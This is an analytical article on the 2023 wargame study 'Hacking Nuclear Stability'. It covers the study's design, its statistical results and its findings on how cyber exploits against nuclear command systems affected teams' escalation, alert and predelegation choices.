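# "Hacking Nuclear Stability" (2023): a wargame study of cyber threats to nuclear command

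## What the study asked and how the wargame worked

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer found that teams in a simulated nuclear crisis took greater risks when they could disable the enemy's nuclear command system by cyber attack than when their own system was vulnerable to one. Only teams with this cyber capability used nuclear weapons. No team cited fear for its own command system in its plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons, although some vulnerable teams gave launch authority to junior commanders or to machines.

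"Hacking Nuclear Stability" tested whether a threat to the computers in nuclear command could push a government into firing first, a fear almost as old as those computers. Jacquelyn Schneider works at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and her co-authors Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer were at the US Naval War College. Between 2018 and 2020, they ran the same three-hour game with 580 people. The study appeared in August 2023 in *International Organization*, an international relations journal.

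### Nuclear command and the incentive to strike first

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, links and computers that a state uses to warn of attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. Nuclear deterrence depends on NC3 because a state deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate after absorbing one (a second strike). Retaliation needs a working chain from the head of government to the submarine or missile silo, so an enemy who cuts that chain can prevent retaliation without destroying the weapons.

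Suppose a government learns in a crisis that its enemy can block its launch orders. If it waits, its missiles may survive but never receive the order to fire, while an order given now would get through. The government may therefore be tempted into preemption, which means striking first because it expects to be attacked or disarmed. Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that the superpowers could come to fear the vulnerability of their command systems so much that they would take seriously the need to strike first.

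A government can relieve that pressure without firing. It can put its nuclear forces on alert, which raises their readiness. It can predelegate, which means authorizing lower commanders in advance to launch under stated conditions. It can also set up an automated launch system, sometimes called a dead hand, in which a machine triggers retaliation without a further human decision. All of these make retaliation more certain but loosen control over the weapons. They reduce the temptation to use nuclear weapons deliberately, but raise the risk of inadvertent use, when a conventional war escalates unintentionally, and of accidental use, which nobody decided on.

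The 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a US nuclear command computer, brought the worry about hackers into US policy. After its release, President Reagan ordered a review, and a 1984 directive warned that foreign states were already exploiting electronic systems of this kind. The United States continued digitising anyway, and in 2017 it began a modernisation that devotes more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue NC3 equipment with digital computing and communications. Military leaders told Congress that deterrence required it, and the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's statement of nuclear policy, listed both ageing components and cyber threats among the system's problems. Schneider and colleagues point out that the modernisation assumes the benefits of digital parts outweigh the new weaknesses they bring.

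Nobody can check that assumption against past cases, because there is no collection of cyber attacks on NC3 to analyse and governments keep secret what they know about their own and each other's weaknesses. "Hacking Nuclear Stability" therefore used a wargame to see at least how people respond when they believe such an attack is possible.

### Three rival hypotheses

Many writers on cyber weapons and nuclear war expect uncertainty to cause preemption. They argue that when a state can't tell whether its forces will keep obeying it, fear leads it to fire early or loosen control over its weapons. A 2021 Carnegie Endowment paper similarly concluded that a cyber attack on nuclear command would put the victim under significant pressure to escalate.

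Other researchers expect uncertainty to cause restraint, because a government unsure whether its own arsenal works has good reason to stay out of a nuclear exchange. Case studies, experiments and earlier wargames had also produced little evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

On the remaining view, the danger comes from misplaced certainty, or more confidence in a judgment or a weapon than the evidence supports. The political scientists Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller had argued that states often go to war because they are too sure of themselves. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay had added a mechanism specific to cyber weapons. A state's access to an enemy network may not last, so the state is under pressure to use it, together with aircraft and missiles, before losing it. The result would be a counterforce campaign, an attack by any means on the enemy's nuclear forces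 and their command.

The researchers divided the teams into four groups to distinguish between these views. Exploit-only teams could cut off the enemy's ability to launch. Vulnerability-only teams faced an enemy who could do the same to them. Dual teams had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and control teams had neither.

| Hypothesis | Exploit-only | Vulnerability-only | Dual | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
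| Uncertainty causes preemption | no added pressure | most nuclear use, alert and predelegation | second most | no added pressure |
| Uncertainty causes restraint | no added restraint | less nuclear use than control | less nuclear use than control; exploit held back | baseline |
| Misplaced certainty causes aggression | more nuclear use and counterforce; exploit used | no added aggression | more nuclear use and counterforce; exploit used | baseline |

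The restraint and misplaced-certainty hypotheses both predict that exploit-only teams will be more aggressive than vulnerability-only teams, so the control teams are needed to distinguish the hypotheses. Compared with the control teams, vulnerability-only teams should be less aggressive if the vulnerability restrains them, and exploit-only teams should be more aggressive if the exploit emboldens them. Dual teams also help, since only the restraint hypothesis predicts that they will be cautious.

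The list of hypotheses changed before publication. In 2021, after the last session, the authors described the game as a test of four ideas: that cyber threats to NC3 cause preemption, that they drive states to alert and predelegation, that mutual vulnerability produces restraint, and that the threats matter little. Misplaced certainty was not among the four, and the only outcome they named was nuclear use. By 2023 they also counted alert, predelegation, automation and counterforce as outcomes, and they wrote that they had not expected players to have more faith in the exploit than in the vulnerability. The games seem to have suggested the hypothesis about misplaced certainty at least as much as they tested it, which is a reason to test it on new players.

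### A session from start to finish

A session began with a briefing for everyone. The organisers randomly divided the players into teams of four to six and randomly assigned each team to one of the four groups. Each team acted as the cabinet of a country called Our State. A facilitator then read from a script. In its *Facilitator Game Overview*, the Hoover Institution allows 150 to 165 minutes without breaks and tells facilitators to answer most questions by saying "use your best judgment" or referring players to the printed materials.

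Before the players had chosen roles, the facilitator gave every team two sheets of "additional critical intelligence", one about the enemy's NC3 and one about its own. Teams with an exploit learned that they had new access to the NC3 of the neighbouring country, Other State. An attack had "a high probability of success" and would cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an undetermined time. It was relatively covert, though Other State might trace it in the long run, and it was unclear how long the access would last. Teams with a vulnerability learned that, according to intelligence reports, Other State had the same kind of access to Our State's NC3 and rated its own chances of success as high. The effect and duration were the same, and it was unclear how to mitigate the weakness. The exploit and vulnerability texts differ slightly, and the differences may partly explain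 what the exploit teams did. Teams without an exploit were told they had no access, and teams without a vulnerability were told they had no weakness.

The players then divided the roles of head of state, defence minister, foreign minister, economic adviser and intelligence adviser among themselves. Groups of six also had a national security adviser. Each player received a booklet. The head of state's booklet, the Hoover Institution's *The Executive*, describes two neighbouring countries with equal armies, economies and nuclear forces. Both have nuclear weapons on bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, as well as centralised, digital NC3 and a second-strike capability.

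The crisis starts in the Gray Region, a coastal part of Our State where about half the people are ethnically Other State. A protest turns into a riot and five people die. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms storm the telecommunications hubs, and by five the next morning Other State has declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, "including the nuclear option". In the booklet, Our State's intelligence service also warns that Other State is willing to use nuclear weapons if its conventional forces face defeat.

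Each team had 50 minutes to agree on a response plan, by majority vote if it could not reach consensus. On the form the players described their course of action and desired end state, ranked their objectives and ticked any of sixteen actions:

- diplomacy, economic incentives and economic punishment
- information operations and intelligence gathering
- mobilising forces, fortifying defences and invading territory
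- air attack, maritime attack and special forces operations
- cyber attack on civilian targets, on military targets or on nuclear command
- nuclear alert and nuclear attack

Every team's form had a box for a cyber attack on nuclear command, even when the team had just read that it had no access. The form had no box for predelegation or automated launch, so the counts for those two choices include only teams that thought of them and wrote them in as free text.

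After finishing the plan, players each completed a survey and then moved on to a second scenario. In it, Other State has invaded Our State, has readied its nuclear forces and, according to the briefing, is considering the "preemptive use of nuclear weapons". The facilitator told teams to treat this as a separate event, unaffected by their earlier actions, though the two intelligence sheets still applied. Teams had 30 minutes this time, and players then completed another survey.

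The surveys were meant to explain the plans. The version for dual teams, the Hoover Institution's *Group 1 Questions (NC3 Access/Vulnerabilities)*, has 32 questions, including repeated ones about whether the player disagreed with the group, so that dissenting views are recorded even when outvoted. Players who had used the exploit could choose among six reasons, such as wanting to limit the enemy's ability to launch or fearing that the access would soon vanish, but no question covered how sure they were that it would work. This gap matters for the third hypothesis, and the authors had to infer confidence from what teams did and wrote.

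### Who played

The sessions listed in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* run from 10 May 2018, in Bangkok, to 27 May 2020, online. In scenario 1 there were 115 teams: 30 dual, 27 exploit-only, 30 vulnerability-only and 28 control. Scenario 2 had 97, because three early sessions stopped after the first scenario; the four groups then numbered 26, 24, 23 and 24. (The session list adds up to 117 teams. Two teams that met at the Naval War College on 18 December 2018 evidently count only towards scenario 2.)

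Of the 580 players, 71 per cent were American and about 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 37 per cent had a background in private industry or the military, 27 per cent in government, 27 per cent in universities and 13 per cent in non-governmental organisations. About 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts and 16 per cent nuclear experts.

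The players' backgrounds varied widely by venue. In Norway and Argentina, they were mostly naval officers. The Bangkok game followed an unofficial dialogue between Indian and Pakistani experts. The game at Sandia National Laboratories drew nuclear engineers and young policy staff, and many players at MIT and Tufts were students. Online players ranged from students to a former head of state.

The handouts were assigned at random, but the players were not a random sample of any population, and the authors call the design quasi-experimental. Random assignment also left the four groups unevenly spread across the venues. At the Naval War College in November 2018, six of the fourteen teams were vulnerability-only and two were dual, while Bergen had no vulnerability-only team. Some of the difference between groups could therefore come from differences between the audiences at the venues.

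### What the design can support

In *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) list what a wargame needs to count as an experiment: random assignment, exact repetition, control over the one thing that varies, systematic recording, and neutrality, meaning that nothing in how the game is run hints at the answer. Most wargames fail on repetition because their sponsors play them only once. The crisis game does well on the first four criteria but less well on neutrality. The organisers advertised it as a generic "international crisis" game, but some announcements mentioned cyber technology. According to a Hoover Institution report, the former US national security adviser H. R. McMaster opened the March 2020 session at Stanford by describing how a country could use cyber attacks to "blind" an adversary before a first nuclear strike. Three of the nine teams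 that used nuclear weapons in the whole study played that day. With numbers this small, that may be chance. Every group at Stanford heard the speech, so it cannot by itself explain a difference between groups, but it may have given the teams holding an exploit the idea of using it this way.

A more basic objection is that the game's cyber weapon is far better than any a government is likely to own. Schneider and colleagues concede that such an exploit is improbable unless the target has built a highly centralised NC3 with very few backups. They chose the worst case on purpose. Earlier research had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour, and a finding that even this weapon made no difference would settle the question, since no reader could object that the weapon was too weak.

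That argument strengthens the finding that vulnerable teams did not strike first, provided the game gave them a fair chance to do so. It doesn't strengthen the finding that the exploit emboldened the teams that had it, because the exploit was nearly perfect and nobody knows how much of the effect would remain with an ordinary one. "Hacking Nuclear Stability" calls for games that vary the exploit's terms.

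The game also had no opponent. Nobody played Other State, no umpire ruled on what happened next, and each scenario consisted of one move. The designers gave up interaction so that they could compare the 115 plans, because with a live enemy each crisis would have taken its own course. They had worried that a single move would produce rash one-off choices, and were partly reassured when many plans contained conditional steps ("if Other State does this, we do that") and when players explained in the survey that they were saving the exploit for later. Players were thinking ahead, but they did not experience the consequences of their decisions. A team that launched the exploit never found out whether it had failed or whether the enemy had noticed and retaliated, and such news would normally correct overconfidence. The game therefore records opening decisions but cannot show how a crisis escalates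 from there.

In SIGNAL, by contrast, a game that Letchford and colleagues built at Sandia and the University of California, Berkeley, three players run rival countries over many rounds, so researchers can follow how a conflict escalates and de-escalates from one turn to the next. Schneider's next project was also closer to this design. The archive entry for the Hoover Institution's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* lists two moves and "1.5 sides", wargamers' shorthand for an adversary played by the organisers.

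The wargame used invented countries so that serving officials would not give away secrets and players would not re-enact a particular dispute. The second aim was only partly met, since 59 per cent said they had a real country in mind, but their choices ranged from India and Pakistan to Venezuela and formed no pattern across sessions. Making the two states exactly equal is a more serious limitation. It left one secret weapon as the only advantage, and the authors observe that players appeared to see it as tipping the balance of power. The weapon might matter less or more between unequal states. At least 40 per cent of respondents said that a stronger or a weaker enemy would have led them to more cyber activity.

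Hardly any of the players had ever held the power to order a nuclear strike, but there is some evidence that expertise makes little difference. Wargames director Jackie Schneider told the news site The Record that cyber experts and nuclear experts play crises "very similarly" and differ mainly in detail. The study's figures give no sign that experts were more careful. In scenario 2, six of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with three of the 49 teams without one. But expertise in nuclear weapons is different from responsibility for their use, and the sample cannot show what a sitting president would do.

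The players also had nothing real to lose. "Hacking Nuclear Stability" argues that a long group discussion draws people in, and cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who recalled players coming to see a game as "either real or as one that could be real". It also reports that 97.5 per cent of players in an online session of the game answered the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people given the same scenario and handouts as an ordinary survey. The players understood the situation better than the survey respondents, which matters because the experiment depends on people taking in two sheets of paper. However, the comprehension questions measure attention and provide little evidence of how afraid the players felt.

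Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue more broadly that wargames have high ecological validity, meaning that the setting resembles the one where real decisions are made. The choice of method can change the result. Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested whether nuclear weapons with specially tailored effects make escalation more likely, using both a survey experiment and the wargame SIGNAL. Survey respondents escalated more when such weapons were available, but the effect was smaller among people who played the game.

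## Teams that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system

No team used nuclear weapons in scenario 1, in which Other State had seized the Gray Region. Most teams relied on diplomacy and sanctions while they mobilised troops and fortified their defences, and 33 per cent put nuclear forces on alert. Almost a quarter of the plans contained the phrase "status quo", and only three teams considered turning the crisis to their own advantage.

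After the invasion in scenario 2, most teams went to war with conventional weapons. Special forces operations appeared in 88 per cent of plans, air attacks in 85 per cent and maritime attacks in 78 per cent. The share of plans that included a nuclear alert rose to 81 per cent. But only 37 per cent of teams launched a counter-invasion and only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons, even though every team had read that Other State was considering a nuclear first strike. Some teams restrained their own members, including one at Tufts that overruled and "impeached" its head of state for pushing to use the nuclear arsenal. Schneider and colleagues credit the nuclear taboo, the widely shared sense that using these weapons is unacceptable, but fear of retaliation would produce much the same restraint.

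### How the groups differed

Every team that used nuclear weapons held the exploit.

| | Exploit-only | Dual | Vulnerability-only | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Cyber attack on enemy NC3, scenario 2 | 82% | 92% | just over 30% (with control) | just over 30% (with vulnerability-only) |
| Nuclear use, scenario 2 | 21% | 11% | 0 | 0 |

In scenario 1, teams with only a vulnerability went on alert exactly as often as control teams. In scenario 2, almost 90 per cent of the teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with roughly three-quarters of the other teams, and vulnerability-only teams did so least often of all. These results count against the preemption hypothesis, while the misplaced-certainty hypothesis predicts the gap between exploit-only and control teams.

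### How strong the evidence is

The article gives percentages without significance tests, and the samples are small. In scenario 2, the published rates of nuclear use correspond to about five of the 24 exploit-only teams and three of the 26 dual teams. In total, about eight of the 50 teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, compared with none of the 47 without one. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.006, the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The counts are approximate because the study's tally by venue shows nine nuclear uses, and a ninth doesn't fit the published percentages for any group. If the ninth was also by a team with an exploit, the p-value falls to about 0.003.

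Comparisons between single groups provide much weaker evidence. The p-value is about 0.05 for exploit-only against control teams (five of 24 against none of 24) and about 0.24 for dual against control teams. It is about 0.46 for exploit-only against dual teams, so the games provide no real evidence that also being vulnerable makes teams with an exploit more careful with nuclear weapons.

The link between having an exploit and using nuclear weapons remains after a check for the uneven spread of the groups across venues, which could also have produced a false result. The nine nuclear uses came from seven different sessions. If each session had the same number of nuclear uses but chance decided which of its teams were responsible, all nine would have been by teams with an exploit, as they were, about eight times in a thousand.

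The evidence on nuclear alert is weaker. In scenario 1, about 22 of 57 teams with an exploit went on alert, compared with 16 of 58 without. If exploits had no effect, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in four. In scenario 2, the p-value depends on the exact number behind "almost 90 per cent". It is about 0.12 if the number was 44 teams out of 50, and about 0.04 if it was 45. Schneider and colleagues conclude that exploits had the larger effect on alert decisions, which may be right, but the data are also consistent with no effect.

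Having a cyber expert on the team did little to change the pattern. In scenario 1, six of the 60 teams with a cyber expert attacked the enemy's NC3, compared with 13 of the 55 teams without one, which might indicate some professional caution. In scenario 2 the difference nearly disappeared, as 29 of 48 teams with a cyber expert and 31 of 49 without one launched the attack. These scenario 2 figures use the total of 60 attacking teams obtained by adding up the sessions, but the study also gives a total of 67. Five teams with a cyber expert and four without one used nuclear weapons.

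All-male teams were somewhat more aggressive than mostly female ones in scenario 2. Of the 27 all-male teams, 25 went on alert and three used nuclear weapons. Of the 14 mostly female teams, ten went on alert and one used nuclear weapons. This is weak evidence that sex affected the decisions, because profession may explain some of the difference. All 17 teams in Norway and Argentina, where the players were mostly naval officers, went on alert.

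### Why teams used the exploit

In scenario 1, 45 per cent of exploit-only teams launched the cyber attack, and dual teams did so about half as often. In both scenarios, the reason players gave most often in the survey was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Many players also called the exploit a "less escalatory option". They valued it because it was covert and Other State might never trace it, and some teams grouped it with special forces raids rather than with air strikes and invasion. Teams might also soon lose their access, which gave them a reason not to wait.

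In her interview with The Record, Schneider suggested that cyber attacks seem mild because their effects are virtual and take time to trace, which puts emotional distance between the victim and the attack. She was describing how people respond to being hacked, but an attacker who expects the enemy to respond that calmly will think the attack carries little risk. That expectation is dangerous with NC3, because a government that finds it cannot launch its missiles may conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way. A few teams saw this danger. One dual team in Norway left the enemy's command system alone in scenario 1 "to avoid unintended effects", and many of the players who held back cited fear of nuclear retaliation or wanted to save the exploit for later.

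Players were more reluctant to use cyber weapons in strategic games held at the Naval War College between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders. Schneider's review of those games, presented in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What War Games Tell Us*, sought to explain this restraint. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2022), in *A Lot of Cyber Fizzle But Not A Lot of Bang*, examined cyber operations of every kind in the same game series as *Hacking Nuclear Stability* and found that they had little influence on how violent the crises became. Before war broke out, teams used them mainly to shape narratives alongside diplomacy, and afterwards to support military operations. The two articles are compatible if an exploit that disables a nuclear arsenal affects crises differently from other cyber operations, in which case we can infer little about ordinary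 hacking from the 2023 results.

Dual teams had a reason to hesitate that exploit-only teams lacked, because Other State could attack their NC3 too. This seems to have mattered in scenario 1. Roughly seven of 30 dual teams used the exploit, compared with 12 of 27 exploit-only teams, and 23 per cent of dual players said the vulnerability had restrained their use of cyber operations. Chance could explain the gap between the teams (the p-value was about 0.1). In scenario 2 the hesitation disappeared, and 92 per cent of dual teams attacked. One online team reasoned that its own NC3 must already be compromised, so it would attack Other State's "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack". Yet dual players reported restraint in their cyber use especially often in scenario 2, which fits poorly with how many of their teams attacked.

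Schneider and colleagues infer that the threat of a cyber attack in return may be too weak to deter one when the stakes are high. Booth and Reddie's *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (2026) gives contrary evidence from Tantalus, a wargame in which each player picks an action, hears any threats from the other players, and may change the action before carrying it out. Across 394 games and 1,090 players, threats deterred planned cyber operations as often as planned conventional attacks. But cyber threats worked less well than nuclear ones, and players seldom tried to deter cyber operations at all. In the crisis game, Other State had threatened to defend the Gray Region by any means, including nuclear weapons, but it tied no threat to a cyber attack on its NC3. The dual teams also knew of a weakness in their own system, and giving up their exploit would not have removed it. Tantalus therefore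 leaves open the possibility that a threat aimed specifically at NC3 attacks would have prevented some of them.

### The cyber commitment problem

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, explain why a state with such an exploit would be inclined to use it and would gain little from threatening to use it. A state can display its nuclear missiles without weakening them, because even an enemy who knows all about them cannot stop every one. Seeing how terrible a war would be gives both sides a reason to settle. But cyber weapons lose their power when the enemy learns of them. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and defenders patched against it within weeks of its discovery.

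A government that has secretly broken into its enemy's nuclear command system holds an advantage it cannot reveal. The enemy keeps bargaining as though its own missiles worked, so in a crisis each side expects the other to back down, and neither does. This is the cyber commitment problem, and Gartzke and Lindsay think it is most dangerous when the victim doesn't notice the intrusion. A victim that finds the intrusion but cannot repair the damage may give way, or may fire whatever weapons it still controls. If it can repair the damage, this restores the balance of power, but the victim now knows how hostile its opponent is, and the crisis may escalate.

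An attacker who uses the exploit also has reason to use other weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay discuss Canopy Wing, a secret Cold War programme that an East German intelligence officer exposed. Its reported aims included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack. They doubt that anyone would have planned to do this without also planning to destroy the Soviet nuclear forces. An enemy that loses its communications will restore them, expect the worst and fix the vulnerability, so the attacker has only one chance to use it.

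One exploit-only team at Harvard faced the commitment problem. In scenario 1 it launched the cyber attack with the instruction "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves". These aims conflict, because an attack that stays hidden can't show the enemy anything. In scenario 2 the same team attacked Other State's NC3 again and announced that it would launch a nuclear attack unless Other State withdrew within three hours. The team's open threat was nuclear, as the theory would predict, since a nuclear threat still works after it is disclosed. But the three hours also gave Other State time to look for the intrusion and repair it.

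The wargame tests only part of Gartzke and Lindsay's theory. It shows that people given a secret exploit against enemy NC3 tend to use it. With no live opponent, it could not show the central part of their argument, that two governments misjudge each other because only one of them knows about the exploit. Schneider and colleagues also quote Gartzke and Lindsay on a "window of opportunity", but that passage describes a narrower case, in which the victim has found the intrusion but cannot yet fix it, and the attacker presses its advantage through visible threats such as mobilised forces. Canopy Wing is a closer parallel to what the teams planned.

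### What the counterforce plans contained

Schneider and colleagues coded the written descriptions of the scenario 2 plans and found that 43 of the 97 teams explicitly discussed counterforce. Twenty of these planned to use only the cyber attack against Other State's nuclear forces. Nineteen combined it with attacks by other means, such as air strikes or special forces. Four planned attacks by other means alone, and none of the four had the exploit.

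"Hacking Nuclear Stability" presents these figures as evidence that the exploit creates incentives for attacks in other domains. The figures are suggestive, but some of the association comes from how the plans were coded. An attack on NC3 counts as counterforce by definition, so the 20 cyber-only plans cannot show that the exploit led to attacks in other domains. The other 23 teams planned to hit nuclear forces by other means, and 19 of them also planned the cyber attack. Since about 60 per cent of all teams chose a cyber attack on nuclear command, one would expect around 14 of the 23 to do so even if the two choices were unrelated. The article also doesn't divide the 43 plans among the four groups. It states that exploit-only teams were more likely to choose air or maritime counterforce strikes but gives no numbers.

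An exploit-only team in Argentina proposed to attack Other State's NC3, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, "then retake lost territory and compel Other Country to surrender". The cyber attack would come first, to stop Other State from launching during the strikes. The strikes would have to find and destroy bombers, land-based missiles and submarines before Other State regained control, and the team did not know how long that would take. If Other State regained control partway through, part of its arsenal would be gone, the rest would be under attack and its army would be losing. The players' booklets had warned that Other State was willing to use nuclear weapons in that situation. The plan could therefore have led to inadvertent nuclear war, even though it included no nuclear strikes.

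Another exploit-only team, at Stanford, would first put its nuclear forces on alert "to reduce vulnerability to preemption" and then trigger the exploit. The alert was a precaution against the enemy's response to the team's own attack, but Other State would see only that its neighbour's nuclear forces were getting ready. Schneider and colleagues think this precaution is probably why alerts and the exploit went together.

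### Were the players overconfident?

Heavy use of the exploit is poor evidence that teams were overconfident in it, although Schneider and colleagues attribute much of this behaviour to overconfidence. Players had read in their handout that the attack had a high probability of success, and in scenario 2 they faced an enemy that was considering a nuclear first strike. A level-headed adviser who believed the handout might well have recommended using the exploit.

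The main argument of "Hacking Nuclear Stability" is that players trusted the exploit more than they feared the vulnerability, although the two handouts used nearly identical language. But the exploit handout presented the high chance of success as a fact, while the vulnerability handout presented it as Other State's own assessment, which Our State knew of only through intelligence reports. Both the intelligence and Other State's assessment could be wrong, so it was at least partly reasonable for players to give the vulnerability less weight. Some vulnerable teams planned to patch the weakness after reading that it was unclear how to mitigate it. That looks more like wishful thinking, though the handout did not rule out a fix.

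The behaviour of teams without an exploit is better evidence, because the handouts did not promise them success, so any confidence was their own. Just over 30 per cent of them, or about 15 teams, included a cyber attack on enemy NC3 in their scenario 2 plans, and many made it central, although they had read that they had no access. One control team at MIT proposed to "deter nuclear attack by cyber attack on nuclear C3". Such confidence has little basis in real operations. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate NC3 but stresses that remote access is operationally difficult to gain. Schneider told The Record that networks change so constantly that something that worked two hours earlier may fail when an operator tries it.

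This evidence is also consistent with teams knowing that an attack on NC3 without the exploit was unlikely to work. Ticking the form's box for attacking nuclear command may have meant "try this if we can". The published totals suggest that teams without the exploit rarely attacked NC3 in scenario 1 and turned to it only after the invasion, when even a small chance of stopping a nuclear attack might have seemed worth trying.

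A study can show overconfidence only by measuring how sure people are and comparing that with how often they are right. The crisis game did neither, although players who held back could tick "concerns about effectiveness" as a reason. The results do support the claim that players treated the exploit as reliable enough to build wider attacks on. Future games could ask each player to estimate the exploit's chance of success before the team decides, and give different teams different odds. The case for overconfidence would be much stronger if teams told the exploit had a one-in-three chance of working used it as readily as teams told it had a nine-in-ten chance.

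## Teams whose own nuclear command system was vulnerable

None of the 23 vulnerability-only teams in scenario 2 used nuclear weapons. They had read that Other State was considering a nuclear first strike and rated its chances of disabling their arsenal as high. They also put their forces on alert less often than any other group. The preemption hypothesis had predicted that they would use nuclear weapons and alert their forces most often.

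Dual teams were also vulnerable, and about three of them used nuclear weapons, but there is little sign that they did so out of fear for their own NC3. Schneider and colleagues found no response plan from any group that linked a nuclear strike to the vulnerability. In the surveys, only one team had a majority of players who said the vulnerability had pushed them towards nuclear use. Most players on that team, which also held the exploit, said the exploit had influenced the decision too.

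In Schneider's games, uncertainty about cyber attacks confused players, made them anxious and slowed them down. She had started her research convinced that uncertainty would be the main path to war, she recalled in *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview.

Still, 23 teams are too few to rule out a modest effect. If vulnerable governments struck first 12 per cent of the time, roughly the rate at which dual teams used nuclear weapons, there would still be no first strikes among 23 teams about one time in twenty.

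### Restraint or incapacity

On vulnerability-only teams, 60 per cent of players in scenario 1 and 48 per cent in scenario 2 said the vulnerability had led to nuclear restraint. Schneider and colleagues count this as evidence that uncertainty causes restraint.

The teams' actions provide less support for the restraint hypothesis. Control teams used no nuclear weapons either, so vulnerable teams could not have used fewer, and in scenario 1 the two groups went on alert equally often. Vulnerable teams went on alert less often in scenario 2, which fits the hypothesis, but with so few teams the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence for restraint therefore comes mainly from the surveys, in which players explained their decisions afterwards. Players who said the vulnerability held them back could not know what they would have done without it, and the control teams' behavior suggests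 that they would have held back anyway.

Some of these players held back because they doubted they could use their nuclear weapons. "We didn't think we'd be able to with their cyber exploit", wrote one at Sandia, and another at MIT doubted whether the country's deterrent "was real". A government in this position believes it has lost its deterrent, and its reason for holding back would disappear if its engineers restored its confidence in the weapons.

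Such doubts also help explain why preemption did not follow. The theory depends on a leader believing that a launch order would get through today but might fail tomorrow. The handout allowed for that belief, since Other State had not yet used its exploit. But some players suspected that Other State was already inside their system, and a leader who thinks the order would fail today gains nothing by launching sooner.

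Other players gave reasons closer to the nuclear taboo, which some scholars regard as a weaker constraint and call a tradition of non-use. A player on a dual team in Norway called firing nuclear weapons "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first", and one on a vulnerability-only team at the Naval War College wanted them for "second strike only". Both players ruled out only first use. People with these views may still want to be certain that they can retaliate, and the taboo gives them little reason to avoid predelegation or automated launch, because they can set up either one without firing a weapon.

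### Whether preemption had a fair test

No enemy acted during the game. Players received no warning of incoming missiles, no communications links failed, and the only time pressure was the 30-minute limit. Leaders who fear for their command system may not feel pressure to fire until an attack seems minutes away, and a discussion around a table may never create that pressure.

However, scenario 2 and the handout had given vulnerable teams the beliefs the theory requires, namely that Other State might strike first and could block their retaliation. The Hoover Institution's *International Crisis Wargame Series* page describes this scenario as "on the brink of nuclear war". If vulnerability alone were enough to make governments strike first, at least a few of the 23 teams should have included a first strike in their plans.

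But the two states were equally strong and both arsenals could survive a first strike, which made preemption unattractive. A vulnerability-only team could not block Other State's launch orders, so Other State would have answered a first strike with whatever weapons survived. A team that waited risked losing its ability to retaliate, but a first strike would have made nuclear war certain.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, describes the argument that preemption becomes more likely when one side is far behind in conventional or nuclear forces. On this view, "only a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system could lead North Korea to fire first. A 2022 North Korean law already threatens preemptive nuclear war if the government judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon". The wargame is evidence against preemption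 between equals with secure arsenals, but it did not test a case like North Korea's.

### Handing over the launch decision

Schneider and colleagues found a different danger in the plans of some vulnerable teams, which tried to protect their second strike by arranging for retaliation without a new order from top leaders. One online team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". A team at MIT planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or if "we lose the war". A player at the Naval War College wrote that the vulnerability had "incentivized devolution and autonomy of nuclear command" and a return to analogue equipment.

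Real governments have made similar arrangements. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan predelegated launch authority in various circumstances. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it tested the communications link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

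A dual team at the Naval War College set a much lower threshold. In scenario 1, before any invasion, it authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons for "either a nuclear attack or successful attack on our NC3", and it planned to tell Other State. The plan makes some sense as deterrence. It puts part of the arsenal beyond the reach of the exploit, and an enemy who knows about the order has a strong reason not to use the exploit at all. But it also allows a nuclear war to start without a nuclear attack and without a decision by the government at the time:

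1. Other State doubts the warning or misjudges the risk, and triggers its exploit to stop Our State from launching. It may see this as a mild step, as many players with an exploit did.
2. A commander at a missile base loses contact with the capital. The attack is covert, so the commander sees only that the link has failed.
3. The commander cannot ask the capital what has happened, because the question would have to travel over the broken link.
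4. The standing order covers a successful attack on NC3. If the commander decides that this is one, the order calls for a launch, and waiting may mean losing the weapons.
5. The commander launches, and Other State retaliates.

This would be inadvertent nuclear use, because Other State meant to prevent a launch and instead caused one. Even without an attack, a failed relay or a faulty software update could cut the link and raise a false alarm, leading the commander to the same conclusion. A launch after such a technical fault would be accidental use. An intruder who only wanted to spy, or a third country, could also break the link by mistake.

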